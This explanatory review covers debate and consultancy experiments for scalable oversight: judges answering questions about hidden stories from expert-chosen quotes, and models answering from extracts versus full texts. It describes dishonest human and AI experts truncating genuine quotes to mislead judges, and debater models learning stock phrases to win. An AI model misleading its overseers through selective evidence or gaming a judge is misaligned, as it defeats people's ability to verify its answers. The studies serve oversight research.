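| Experts | Average rounds | Quoted characters per session | Share of the story | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.7 | 980 | 3.5% | 84% |
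| One person | 4.0 | 1,610 | 5.8% | 74% |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 3.8 | 480 | 1.7% | 78% |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 4.2 | 710 | 2.6% | 80% |

Judges of human debates saw fewer than 200 of a story's roughly 5,000 words, about as much as judges saw in the 2022 snippets.

Accuracy did not rise with the amount of quoted text. Judges saw the most of the story in human consultancies, where they did worst. They saw about half as much in GPT-4 debates as in human debates, yet their accuracy was not significantly lower. These results don't show that extra quotes do harm, because judges tend to ask for more quotes when they are stuck or suspicious.

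Michael and colleagues suggest another reason debaters needed fewer quotes. When an opponent who knows the story doesn't dispute a claim, the judge has some reason to believe it without seeing the passage. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge must ask for evidence for almost everything.

The 74% figure overstates how well judges did in human consultancies. Their average score was −1.24, so they would have scored higher by giving each option 50% and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of this. Judges were also confident in enough wrong answers to cancel out nearly all their gains on other questions. The average score in human debates was −0.89.

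### An invoice in a stolen car

One pair of sessions shows how a judge can see more of a story and still misunderstand it. Michael and colleagues chose this pair because debate succeeded and consultancy failed, so it is an illustration, not a typical case. In the story, *The Cool War*, a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm, and the question is why. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the distractor is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

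In both sessions, the expert defending the distractor quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quote is genuine, and on its own it seems to settle the question.

In the debate, the opponent answered with later passages. In one, the Cubans have been caught with a cache of arms and say that "a fat little Russian" framed them. In another, Pashkov has taken an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, where the authorities will find it. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

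The consultancy lasted 11 rounds. The judge asked for the best evidence for the other answer, a summary of the plot, the story's opening and its ending. The consultant provided something each time and quoted part of the sentence about the arrest, but stopped just before the Cubans' complaint. The consultant also quoted the passage where Pashkov pockets the invoice, but not the one where he plants it. The judge suspected the consultant was hiding evidence, but still chose the distractor, with 60% confidence.

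Software can confirm that a quote matches the story word for word, but this doesn't stop an expert from ending the quote too soon. Participants discussed failures like this in regular feedback sessions and recommended that judges ask the consultant to extend a particular quote, request passages from parts of the story not yet covered, and argue for the other answer so that the consultant would have to find evidence against it. These methods let judges choose some of the extracts, but they have to guess where to look.

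### AI experts and transcripts of fixed length

Khan and colleagues used AI experts and a larger group of trained human judges. They recruited 30 people at $35 an hour and trained them for a week on easier questions about magazine articles, showing them the right answer after each one. They kept the 21 who agreed most with the other judges and wrote good explanations. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions over four weeks, without learning whether they were right.

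Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words, with up to 150 words per round for each debater or 300 for a consultant. The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a late-2023 model, which drafted 16 versions of each argument. A second copy, standing in for the judge, chose the most persuasive one. Verified quotes appeared in green and quotes that did not match the story in yellow.

Judges were right 88% of the time with debates and 78% with consultancies. Accuracy with only the question and options was 60%, but this was measured on a separate set of 24 questions. Part of the 28-point difference between debates and this baseline could therefore come from easier questions in the main test, and the 60% figure could be off by several points because the sample is small.

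The retained gain depends heavily on the ceiling, which is the accuracy careful readers would reach on these questions. For debates, the retained gain is 97% if the ceiling is the published 89%, but 70% if it is 100%. The true ceiling is probably between the two.

Judges also had a useful sense of when they might be wrong. In debates where they only read the finished transcript, they made 65% of their judgments with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. About 77% of the rest must have been correct. Abstaining helped judges much less in the October 2022 follow-up to the snippet experiment.

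Combining several judges raised accuracy further. In debates, a confidence-weighted vote of six judgments per question was right 95% to 98% of the time. Each judge received a newly generated transcript, so the six judges saw six separate selections of quotes. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the vote mainly corrects judges' mistakes or compensates for weak debaters. If it mainly compensates for weak debaters, one judge with a better selection of quotes might do nearly as well at much lower cost.

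### Mistakes and missing quotes

Both teams labelled the likely causes of judges' mistakes, often more than one per session. In consultancies, the main cause was evidence that the judge never saw. Michael and colleagues found that judges had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of their mistakes, and Khan and colleagues found the same in 74%.

The most common problem in debates was the evidence used by the honest debater, who defended the right answer. In 46% of the mistakes in human debates, this debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 67% of the mistakes in AI debates, the honest debater chose quotes poorly. Often the debater left out a passage from the story that clearly supported the right answer or disproved an opponent's claim. Some debaters wasted space by repeating earlier quotes.

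The percentages for the human sessions imply 24 mistakes in debates and 25 in consultancies, so the 46% is about 11 debates. If better quotes had led judges to the right answer in all 11, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 92%, almost the estimated ceiling. That is a best case, because several of these debates had other problems. The judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of debate mistakes and stopped after a single round in 25%.

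These analyses probably overstate the importance of quotes somewhat, because the ideal passage is easier to spot once the right answer and the outcome are known. The teams also don't report how often honest debaters chose poor quotes in debates that judges got right. If that was common too, poor quotes may not explain why judges got the other debates wrong.

Some answers are also hard to support with quotes. Khan and colleagues listed this as a cause of 26% of debate mistakes, and in 14% the right answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Choosing better quotes would help only a little with those questions.

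### How long a judgment takes

Neither experiment reports the time per question for each kind of session, but the totals allow a rough estimate. Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. If the hours cover only the main test and the trials leading up to it, which produced 3,315 judgments, the average is at least 18 minutes. Reading 900 words takes about four minutes, so judges must have spent much of their time thinking, writing questions and explaining their decisions. In interactive sessions, they also waited 30 to 60 seconds for each new round.

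Reading a whole story takes 15 to 30 minutes, so a nine-minute judgment would save about 40% to 70% of that time, but an 18-minute one might save nothing. With 20 questions on the same story, even nine minutes is at least three times as long as QuALITY's careful readers needed per question. Debate could save much more time on a text that takes days to read, if a similar number of quotes is still enough.

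Michael and colleagues describe their debates as 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the difference in the number of rounds, but debaters wrote more per round. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,600 characters of expert text per debate and 4,000 per consultancy, so judges had only about 11% less to read in debates. Participants could also leave a session and come back later, so the time from start to finish would be a poor measure of effort. In the debate about Pashkov, for example, the judge apologised for having misread something the week before.

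### Why these debates worked when the 2022 debates did not

In 2022, adding written arguments to snippets didn't help judges who could also search the story. The later experiments had better results, but they changed many things at once, and some of those changes explain the improvement less well than they first seem to.

Michael and colleagues think that letting judges ask questions helped. In their early trials without it, debates were more confusing and often ended too soon. But Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they took part or only read a finished debate. Questions from the judge therefore aren't necessary, at least when the debaters have three rounds to answer each other.

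Both teams' judges had a lot of practice. Michael and colleagues' participants had argued both sides themselves and knew the usual tricks. Khan and colleagues' judges had passed a week of training and a week of tests. Practice probably helped, but it can't fully explain the results, because the October 2022 follow-up also used carefully selected judges and the arguments still didn't help them.

The judges differed more clearly in how much effort they put into each question. Bonuses encouraged the April 2022 judges to move on quickly, while the later judges earned an hourly wage and spent several minutes or more on each question. The later judges also had no access to the story, so they couldn't skim it instead of reading what the experts wrote.

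The choice of questions may also matter. Both later teams used only questions for which every careful reader had chosen the official answer. This should exclude many of the interpretive questions that Parrish and colleagues suspected made their debates so difficult.

Most importantly, the experiments made different comparisons. The 2022 studies compared judges who saw snippets for both answers with judges who saw the same snippets plus arguments. The later studies compared debate between two opposing experts with consultancy, in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate can beat consultancy even if the arguments add nothing, because one debater is always looking for quotes that support the right answer. The later successes therefore don't contradict the earlier finding that arguments add little to a good set of snippets from both sides.

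### The missing quotes-only group

Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues showed human judges the quotes from a debate without the arguments. Khan and colleagues removed the arguments only in a test with AI judges.

Some evidence suggests that quotes help judges more than arguments do. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest one, given their overall accuracy of 74%. That is about the same as in debates, so having an expert who wants to reveal the right passages may matter more than hearing two sides argue. In a survey during Khan and colleagues' preparatory trials, 13 of 16 judges said they relied mostly on quotes. However, people don't always know what persuaded them, and an honest consultant's arguments are also more likely to be true.

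Other evidence suggests that the debaters' arguments help judges, because many quotes make little sense alone. In the debate about Pashkov, the honest debater quotes Pashkov's reply when someone asks his hospital gown size: "Short and fat." The quote is useful only because the debater explains that it identifies Pashkov as the "fat little Russian" in another quote. A judge who saw both lines in a list might not connect them. Debaters can also use arguments to explain how events fit together, or to point out that a later scene changes a quote's meaning.

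The benefits of quotes and arguments may also depend on each other. Debaters choose quotes that fit their arguments, and in interactive debates they choose some at the judge's request. Removing the arguments afterwards would show how well those quotes work alone, but experts might choose different quotes if they knew judges would see nothing else. Parrish and colleagues' snippets had the same limitation.

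A list of quotes is quicker to read than a debate, which matters to someone checking an AI system's answer. Quotes made up about 27% of the text in human debates. Judges who read only the quotes could therefore skip almost three-quarters of the text and might do nearly as well, but they would be less accurate if they needed the explanations to understand the quotes.

### Newer experiments with human judges

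Two larger studies from 2025 and 2026 tested debate with human judges, but neither used a hidden story or isolated the effect of quotes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged whether claims about the disease were true. They did so after three rounds of either a debate between two AI experts or a consultancy with one, and the experts could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancies.

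Judges' average accuracy changed little in consultancies, but according to the published breakdown, it rose from about 61% to about 84% when the consultant was right and fell from about 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. Judges of the long stories also did well with an expert who defended the truth and badly with one who didn't. The COVID-19 judges could draw on what they already knew about the subject, so their accuracy doesn't measure how much they learned from the cited sources. Each task took them about 11 minutes, close to the lower estimate for Khan and colleagues' judges.

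*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The experts were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than those in the earlier experiments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debates (p = 0.028) but changed little with consultancies, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Starting accuracy was low because the researchers deliberately included many people who held a false belief about the topic.

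The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. More importantly, the experts argued from general knowledge and had no text that the judges lacked, so there were no verified passages whose effect could be measured.

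The main evidence on people judging a text they can't see is still from experiments in 2023 and 2024. In September 2026, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* relied on Michael and colleagues for the finding that consultants mislead people by obscuring evidence. A month later, Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier work on debate and cited no newer experiment in which people judged a hidden text. The AI models that serve as experts have improved greatly since those experiments. Current ones might choose much better quotes for the right answer, but they might also be much better at finding misleading quotes for the wrong one. No experiment with human judges and a hidden story has measured which effect is larger.

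## Language models answering from extracts instead of the full story

Researchers have so far run some comparisons only with language models, including one between quotes alone and quotes with arguments. Results for extracts versus full text changed as models improved. In 2019, a weak model answered questions about long passages better from selected sentences than from the whole passage. By 2025, a stronger model did best with the whole text, but scored within five points of that from only about a third of it.

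### Why researchers use models as judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges instead of people because models cost less and let them iterate faster. Their experiment needed about five million model calls. Khan and colleagues could test model judges on 400 questions, compared with 47 in their main test with people.

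Researchers can also test the same model on the same question with no text, with extracts and with the whole story, because it keeps no memory of earlier trials. A person who has read one debate about a story would remember it when judging a second debate about the same story, so each story could appear only once in Khan and colleagues' human trials.

Experiments with language models can't measure how much time extracts save people, because models don't tire, skim or rush to earn bonuses. A model may also have seen the story in training, since most of QuALITY's texts come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Testing the model without any text helps to detect this. Khan and colleagues' model judges scored 48% on two-option questions without the text, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so memory doesn't seem to have helped them.

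Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments, were overconfident, and sometimes accepted quotes that software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Some changed their decision when the two answers swapped places. Human judges of the same debates were slightly underconfident and paid little attention to the order of the answers.

### When a shorter text helped a weak reader

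Perez and colleagues trained a version of BERT on RACE passages of at most 12 sentences and tested it on passages of at least 27. They also trained it on middle-school exams and tested it on harder high-school ones. The model read either the full passage or 6 to 12 sentences that evidence agents had picked to support competing answers.

| What the model read | Accuracy on long passages | Accuracy on high-school exams |
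|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Random sentences | 44.7% | 47.0% |
| Full passage | 44.1% | 50.7% |
| Sentences from the best agent | 50.2% | 53.0% |
| Full passage, after training on all of RACE | 60.0% | 63.2% |

On long passages, selected sentences raised accuracy by six percentage points. Random sentences barely helped, so the improvement came from the selection and not just from the shorter text. But the extracts made up for only part of what the model lacked in training, since the same kind of model scored 60.0% from the full passage after training on all of RACE, which includes long passages and about ten times as many examples.

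The 2.3-point gain on high-school exams is weaker evidence. It comes from the best of five selection methods, and three of the others scored within half a point of the full passage. Accuracy rose on the types of question the model handled worst with the full passage, but fell on easier questions it could answer by matching words. Neither result is good evidence about people, because someone who can understand ten sentences can usually understand thirty.

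QuALITY's texts were too long for most models in 2021, so Pang and colleagues had a program pick the sentences most similar to the question until they added up to 300 words, roughly 6% of a typical text. The best model, DeBERTaV3-large, scored 55.4% with these extracts and 43.3% without any text. Judging by the published breakdown, the extracts added about 16 points on the easier questions but only 8 on HARD ones.

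Models that could take in most or all of the text did even worse, scoring 39.5% or less, so there was no useful full-text score to compare with the scores from extracts. The top system on Pang and colleagues' leaderboard, last updated in September 2024, gave GPT-4o retrieved passages and summaries. It scored 83.1% overall and 77.3% on HARD questions, which were 10 and 12 points below people's scores.

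### Searching with the right answer

Pang and colleagues also tried using the right answer as the search query, which is impossible in practice. The best model then scored 78.3%, about 15 points below people's 93.5%. They concluded that the questions require reasoning over the full passage, not just relevant extracts.

The test doesn't establish this, because a strong reader might have answered many more questions from the same 300 words. GPT-4o later scored 74.1% when given a similar amount of text, which a program had selected without access to the answer, and 81.7% when given about twice as much.

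The sentences most similar to the right answer may not be the best evidence for it. For example, none of the snippets supporting the right answer about the retired space pilot states that answer, so a search for similar wording could easily miss them.

The 78.3% may also be too high. Extracts chosen for their similarity to the right answer contain a clue, because a model can pick the option they most resemble. Models trained only on RACE, with its ordinary passages, scored just 52% to 60% with these extracts. The top score came from RoBERTa-base trained on QuALITY, which scored only 40.0% when the program used the question to choose extracts. It also did almost as well on HARD questions (77.7%) as on the full set, while the models trained only on RACE scored five to eight points lower on HARD questions. These results would be expected if RoBERTa-base had learned to use the clue from training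 examples with extracts chosen in the same way.

So the experiment doesn't show how many QuALITY questions a good reader could answer from 300 well-chosen words. The weak readers and crude search would make the score too low, and the clue would make it too high.

### Quotes with and without arguments

Khan and colleagues measured a floor and a ceiling for their model judges, which they did not do for people on the same questions. The strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, scored about 48% with no text, 54% after consultancies, 76% after debates and 92.5% with the story. For debates, this gives a retained gain of about 62%:

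(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 ≈ 62%

Debate raised accuracy by about 28 points over the no-text score for both models and people. Consultancy added only 6 points for models but 18 for people. Results from model judges therefore closely matched the benefit people got from debate but understated how much people could learn from one expert.

In an appendix, Khan and colleagues also tested whether the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, needed the arguments. The AI experts supplied only quotes, only arguments, or both. In debates and consultancies alike, the judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues explain that experts defending a wrong answer can lie more easily when they write in their own words.

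This is the closest substitute for the missing quotes-only group of human judges, and the experts could choose their quotes knowing that the judge would see nothing else. But people might need the arguments more than GPT-4-Turbo does, because it may be better at connecting disjointed quotes and its preference for long arguments may make it easier to mislead. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their human trials because they thought this would read more naturally, so they did not test whether people do better without them.

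In a related 2023 trial, researchers at Anthropic trained the judge as well as the debaters. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument with verified quotes, and a judge model without the story chose between two answers. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. A judge that saw only the questions and options stayed at about 67%, even after training, so the arguments and quotes added about 6 points at first and 11 later.

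The 67% floor is much higher than Khan and colleagues' 48%, probably because the Anthropic team chose questions at random while Khan and colleagues used only HARD ones. Before the Anthropic researchers began training their model judge, debaters learned to win with stock phrases, such as conceding that the other answer might look correct "at first glance".

Kenton and colleagues tested whether Khan and colleagues' results held for other models and texts. They used four judge models of varying ability and three sets of questions with source articles, including QuALITY. Every judge did best when it read the article. Three of the judges did better with debates containing verified quotes than with no article, but Gemma 7B, the weakest, did not. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, so the extra quotes and arguments seem to have added little.

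Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges did worse with debates than they could have, because models are trained far more on answering questions directly than on weighing two sides. If so, the results may understate how much debate helps people.

### Newer models with extracts and full texts

*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) provides the clearest recent comparison on QuALITY. A program split each text into chunks of up to 100 tokens and gave GPT-4o those most similar to the query, up to a fixed total. The chunks appeared either in their original order or with the most similar first. The test covered all 2,086 questions in one part of QuALITY, each with four answer options.

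| Text shown | Share of an average text | GPT-4o, original order | GPT-4o, most similar first | GPT-4o-mini, original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 9% | 74.1% | 73.0% | 68.2% |
| 1,000 tokens | 17% | 81.7% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| 2,000 tokens | 34% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 77.1% |
| 4,000 tokens | 69% | 88.9% | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| Full text | 100% | 91.2% | – | 81.0% |

Laitenberger and colleagues don't report how GPT-4o scores without the text, so it's uncertain how much of the gain from reading the full story it kept when given only extracts. If it would score between 25% and 50% without the text, it kept 58% to 74% of the gain with 500 tokens and 88% to 93% with 2,000. Some of its accuracy could also come from having seen the stories in training.

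The stronger model's score fell more when it read only extracts. With 500 tokens, GPT-4o scored 17 points below its full-text score, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 13 points below. Models have come to benefit more from the full text since Perez and colleagues' experiment, in which the full passage was barely more useful to BERT than no passage. A stronger model can make more use of the rest of the text, so its score falls further when a program leaves that text out.

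Extracts are still useful when texts are very long. On novels averaging 184,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 93.1% with 30,000 tokens of extracts, then fell slightly with 40,000. The drop could be chance, since there were only 229 questions, but adding more text had clearly stopped helping much.

Questions that depend on several facts are a greater problem. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used news questions that each required two to four facts from different articles. When a program retrieved ten chunks, it found at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions correctly from the ten chunks and 86% from full articles. But the full articles were chosen to include all the right ones, while the program had to search 609 articles, so the 26-point difference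 includes the effect of having to find the right articles.

A fairer test in the same paper used 11 scientific papers per question for both methods. All five leading models did better with the full papers than with three retrieved paragraphs. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.67 out of 1 with the full papers and 0.54 with the better of two ways of showing the paragraphs. There were only 38 answerable questions, so the 0.13 gap amounts to about five questions. Three other models showed the same pattern on 200 questions. But three paragraphs are a very small extract, and more might have narrowed the gap.

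Banerjee and colleagues also found that retrieval gets harder when a question requires an inference. One question asks which character can't eat brandade, a fish dish, and the evidence is a line in which Stuart mentions being vegan. The question and the line share no important words. To be sure of including the evidence for questions like this, the program had to retrieve about a fifth of the text, whether the text was 10,000 or a million characters long. Questions that asked directly about fish-based meals needed less.

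*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, a 2025 survey, similarly recommends full texts when the evidence is spread out and retrieval when it is sparse, provided that the search is accurate.

None of these newer studies reports a separate comparison of extracts and full texts for QuALITY's HARD questions. Without one, a low score with extracts is not enough to show that the extracts caused it, because a model can also do badly on hard questions when it has the full text. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test of models on long texts, GPT-5 scored 85.2 on easy questions and 48.4 on the most difficult ones.

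### What could carry over to people

The findings about retrieval are the ones that best apply to human readers, because they don't depend on who reads the extracts. If a program finds all the necessary facts for only 19% of questions, a person who sees only its extracts will also lack evidence for most of the rest. People might still guess correctly or fill gaps from general knowledge, as models do.

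Models and people also seem to react similarly to incomplete evidence. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a system that gave GPT-5.4 retrieved pages handled only 22.0% of unanswerable questions correctly, while several models that read the document text directly scored above 78%. The system seems to have answered anyway because the pages were partly relevant. Goyal and colleagues' participants accepted most wrong answers when they saw only one of the two paragraphs they needed.

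Two ways of presenting extracts would be easy to test with people. Keeping the chunks in their original order improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.6 points at 2,000 tokens, without adding any text. The human debates in 2023 listed quotes in story order, but nobody compared that with another order. Banerjee and colleagues found that four of the five leading models they tested did better when the retrieved paragraphs came with the title and abstract of their source, which might help people too.

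The amount of text needed is harder to generalize from models to people. GPT-4o came close to its full-text score with about a third of a QuALITY text, which a person could read in roughly 5 to 10 minutes instead of 15 to 30. With 9% of the text, it scored 17 points below its full-text score. The extracts in the human snippet and debate experiments usually covered less than 6% of a story, so those experiments can't show whether people would also do nearly as well with a third of the story as with all of it.

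## Why selected passages seem to help less on harder questions

Comparisons within single experiments suggest that extracts help somewhat less on harder questions, although this depends on what "harder" means. Comparing the following two experiments reveals little about difficulty because they differed in so many other ways. Extracts raised judges' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on RACE's exam questions, while snippets raised it by only about six points on questions about long stories.

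### Why the two gains aren't comparable

| | RACE passages | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group had | No text | 90 seconds with a searchable story |
| Answer options | Four | Two |
| Who chose the extracts | A program, one sentence per option | Writers who had read the story, up to three snippets per option |
| Judges could read the rest | No | Yes |
| Time limit | None reported | 90 seconds, then 30 to answer |
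| Gain in accuracy | 21 points | About 6 points |

The baseline probably matters most. Many people can finish a RACE passage in about 90 seconds. If Parrish and colleagues had run their experiment on RACE, most of the comparison group would have read the whole passage and scored around 82%. Extracts could hardly have added anything, so the experiment would have shown a smaller benefit on these exam questions than on the long stories.

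Changing the baseline for the long stories also makes a large difference. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only a question and two options. Judges with both snippets and the story scored about 73%, 13 points higher.

The number of options matters too, because a judge who guesses between two options is already right half the time, so learning the answer improves accuracy less. If judges either know an answer or pick at random, extracts raised the share of RACE questions they knew from 37% to 64%, a gain of about 28 points. Under the same assumption, snippets raised the share on the long stories from 34% to 46%, a gain of 12 points. Measured from Khan and colleagues' floor, the long-story gain would be 26 points, almost the same as on RACE.

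That last figure overstates how much the snippets helped, because the judges also had the story. The baseline is also uncertain and comes from questions chosen with a stricter filter. Even so, the baseline and the number of answer options could together explain nearly all of the apparent difference.

Psychologists face a similar problem when they test whether hurried reading harms memory for some kinds of information more than others. Duggan and Payne (2009) warn in *Text Skimming* that equal changes from different starting scores may not reflect equal changes in what people understand or remember. Gains from 52.5% and 67% may therefore not be comparable, even after correcting for guessing.

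### Comparisons within one experiment

Perez and colleagues showed people one sentence supporting one answer option and published the results by question type. The results show how often people chose the supported option, whether it was right or wrong. The averages over the eight agents are calculated from the published figures.

| RACE questions | Most persuasive agent | Average of eight agents | Sentences that people selected |
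|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 47.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| Recognising a paraphrase | 43.6% | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| Reasoning from one sentence | 42.3% | 38.8% | 41.7% |
| Reasoning from several sentences | 41.9% | 38.7% | 41.7% |
| Ambiguous | 34.3% | 36.1% | 38.5% |
| Middle-school exams | 44.3% | 41.8% | 46.4% |
| High-school exams | 41.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% |

The difference between word-matching and ambiguous questions is almost 13 points with the most persuasive agent, but only four with the agent that predicts the change in probability and six with sentences that people selected. The test had 100 questions, an average of 20 per type, so a few unusual questions could produce differences this large.

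The difference between school levels is smaller but more consistent. All eight agents were less persuasive on high-school questions, by about three to six points. This is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because every agent worked on the same questions.

These figures measure how often people agreed with the sentence they saw, not how often they answered correctly. Each of the four options had its own supporting sentence, and only one option was right, so people who always answered correctly would have agreed with the sentence only 25% of the time. A low figure could therefore mean that the sentences were weak, or that people correctly resisted the ones supporting wrong answers. The table shows that single sentences swayed people less on some types of question, but it doesn't show that people learned less from them.

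In the snippet experiment, snippets raised judges' accuracy less on questions whose distractors had fooled hurried readers, but raised it most on the questions that judges with only the story found hardest.

Chance may explain part of this pattern. If the questions that tempted only one group of readers divide evenly between the two groups, the six-point difference between the largest and smallest gains is about two standard errors. If judges with the story alone did worse on one set of questions by chance, the gain from snippets on that set would also be inflated.

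### Evidence spread across the story

A few snippets can't show all the evidence if it is spread across a long story. Pang and colleagues asked their careful readers how much of the text someone would need to answer each question. The readers thought at least a third of the text was necessary for 26.1% of HARD questions and 21.7% of the easier ones. They thought at least a long paragraph or two was necessary for 81.3% of HARD questions and 73.9% of the easier ones.

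Both differences are small, and the readers barely agreed with one another on these ratings. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their median agreement was 0.12 for the ratings and 0.71 for the answers. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences, so these could be larger than they appear. But the ratings only weakly support the idea that HARD questions are hard because their evidence is scattered.

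Scattered evidence better explains the contrast between long stories and short passages. A writer in the snippet experiment could show at most 750 characters (about 135 words) to support an option. According to the careful readers, most questions about the stories, HARD or not, need at least a long paragraph or two.

The evidence from the short passages is mixed. In Zou and colleagues' study, students who could see only five words lost much more accuracy on questions about a whole passage than on questions about a particular fact, cause or inference. But Perez and colleagues' table shows almost no difference between reasoning from one sentence and reasoning from several.

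The debates show that a question can depend on much of a story and still be answerable from a few quotes. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that could be answered from a sentence or two, and their judges still did well after seeing about 3.5% of the story. However, the judges also had debaters to explain how the quotes fitted together. Among the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the researchers found only one in which the answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

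### What skimming does to understanding

Selected passages may also help less on harder questions because they don't show how distant parts of a story are connected. This would matter most if hurried readers already struggle to make those connections.

Duggan and Payne tested what people gain from skimming. In their first experiment, 32 students had enough time to read about half of each of two magazine articles, which were just over 3,000 words long. They could skim the whole of one article as they liked, but had only the first or second half of the other and read it straight through. They then judged whether statements about each article were true.

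Skimming helped students remember important ideas, but not minor details or inferences from the text. In a second experiment, Duggan and Payne found no advantage for skimming, even for important ideas, over reading the first or second half of every paragraph.

Skimmers spent more time on early pages, the tops of pages and the beginnings of paragraphs. Duggan and Payne suggest that people read a passage until it stops providing enough new information and then jump to the next. Someone who reads this way could easily miss a later sentence that changes the meaning of an earlier one, as in QuALITY's question about the Chevrolet ad.

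The eye-movement study *One page of text* found that people skimming a single page spread their attention evenly across it but seldom reread, and less rereading was associated with lower comprehension. A reader who doesn't reread has fewer chances to connect a later event with an earlier one.

These findings support the idea that hurried judges can find individual facts but have trouble combining them. They are only indirect evidence, though, because Duggan and Payne's students didn't know the test questions in advance and had to answer from memory. Judges in the snippet experiment knew the question and could search the story for the answer.

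It is also unclear whether hurried reading harms inferences more than other kinds of understanding. Duggan and Payne describe experiments from 1982 in which faster reading reduced memory for important statements, unimportant statements and inferences by about the same amount. They found little evidence in earlier research that skimmers manage to focus on the most valuable parts of a text. *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance* draws on partly different research and reports a smaller loss for important information than for unimportant information.

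### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Parrish and colleagues noted in their follow-up that when a question asks for an interpretation, both answers can be partly right. Good snippets may then support each answer, and seeing more of them won't necessarily help a judge decide.

This can explain a difference between HARD and easier questions only if HARD questions require more interpretation. Pang and colleagues classified 500 questions by the reasoning they seemed to need. They put 30% of HARD questions and 25% of easier ones in the category for interpretation and symbolism, a difference that could be due to chance. They worked mainly from the questions and options, without reading the full stories, so they may have misclassified some questions.

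Even if HARD questions really are interpretive more often, the difference is too small to explain much of why extracts seem to help less on them. Suppose extracts are useless for interpretive questions and equally helpful for all others. They could then help with 70% of HARD questions and 75% of easier ones, so an average gain of 10 points on easier questions would be about 9.3 points on HARD ones.

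Careful readers' disagreements with the official answers suggest that ambiguity plays a somewhat larger role. In Pang and colleagues' final accuracy test, the majority vote differed from the official answer on 10.9% of HARD questions (about 18) and 3.0% of easier ones (about 6). These readers had the whole text and no time limit, so a lack of time can't explain the disagreements. Some of the questions may be ambiguous, and others may just be easy to get wrong.

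Even with Michael and colleagues' stricter filter, debaters rated the official answer as totally ambiguous or arguable 10% of the time. If extracts can't help with a tenth of the questions, the average gain will be about a tenth smaller. The snippet experiment had a looser filter, so ambiguity probably reduced its gain by more than that, but ambiguity would have to affect most of the questions to explain a gain as small as six points.

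### Genuine quotes that support the wrong answer

Quotes may mislead people more easily on HARD questions, because QuALITY's bonuses encouraged writers to create wrong answers that seem to fit something in the story.

However, the harm depends heavily on who chooses the quotes. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, which all used the same kind of HARD question, human consultants defending a wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because they could tell from its poor arguments that the answer was wrong. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results don't show how well current models can mislead people.

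Misleading quotes, rather than question difficulty, may explain part of the difference between the exam passages and the long stories. The writers in the snippet experiment knew the whole story and had a financial incentive to mislead judges, so they were probably better at finding misleading passages than Perez and colleagues' programs. On RACE, adding the sentences selected for wrong options did little net harm to accuracy. Nobody has tested whether the writers' misleading snippets did more harm.

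### Questions that defeat a quick search

Because hurried readers' failures define the HARD label, extracts that come from a similar quick search should help less with HARD questions.

Results from language models also suggest that the difficulty lies partly in finding the right passages, not only in understanding them. When a program selected sentences similar to the question, Pang and colleagues' best 2021 model gained about twice as much on easier questions as on HARD ones. When the program searched with the right answer instead, the model gained about 33 points on easier questions and 28 on HARD ones, a much smaller relative difference. Extracts chosen this way contain a clue to the answer, which inflates both gains, but the clue was present for both kinds of question.

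It is less clear how this applies to snippets that people select. Writers who have read a whole story can find passages that a keyword search would miss, so their snippets should be useful even when a quick search fails. Filtering out questions that judges can answer by searching might even increase the benefit of such snippets, because good snippets have more room to help on the questions that remain. The small gains on questions whose distractors had fooled hurried readers don't fit this prediction. Perhaps the snippets for those distractors were also especially convincing.

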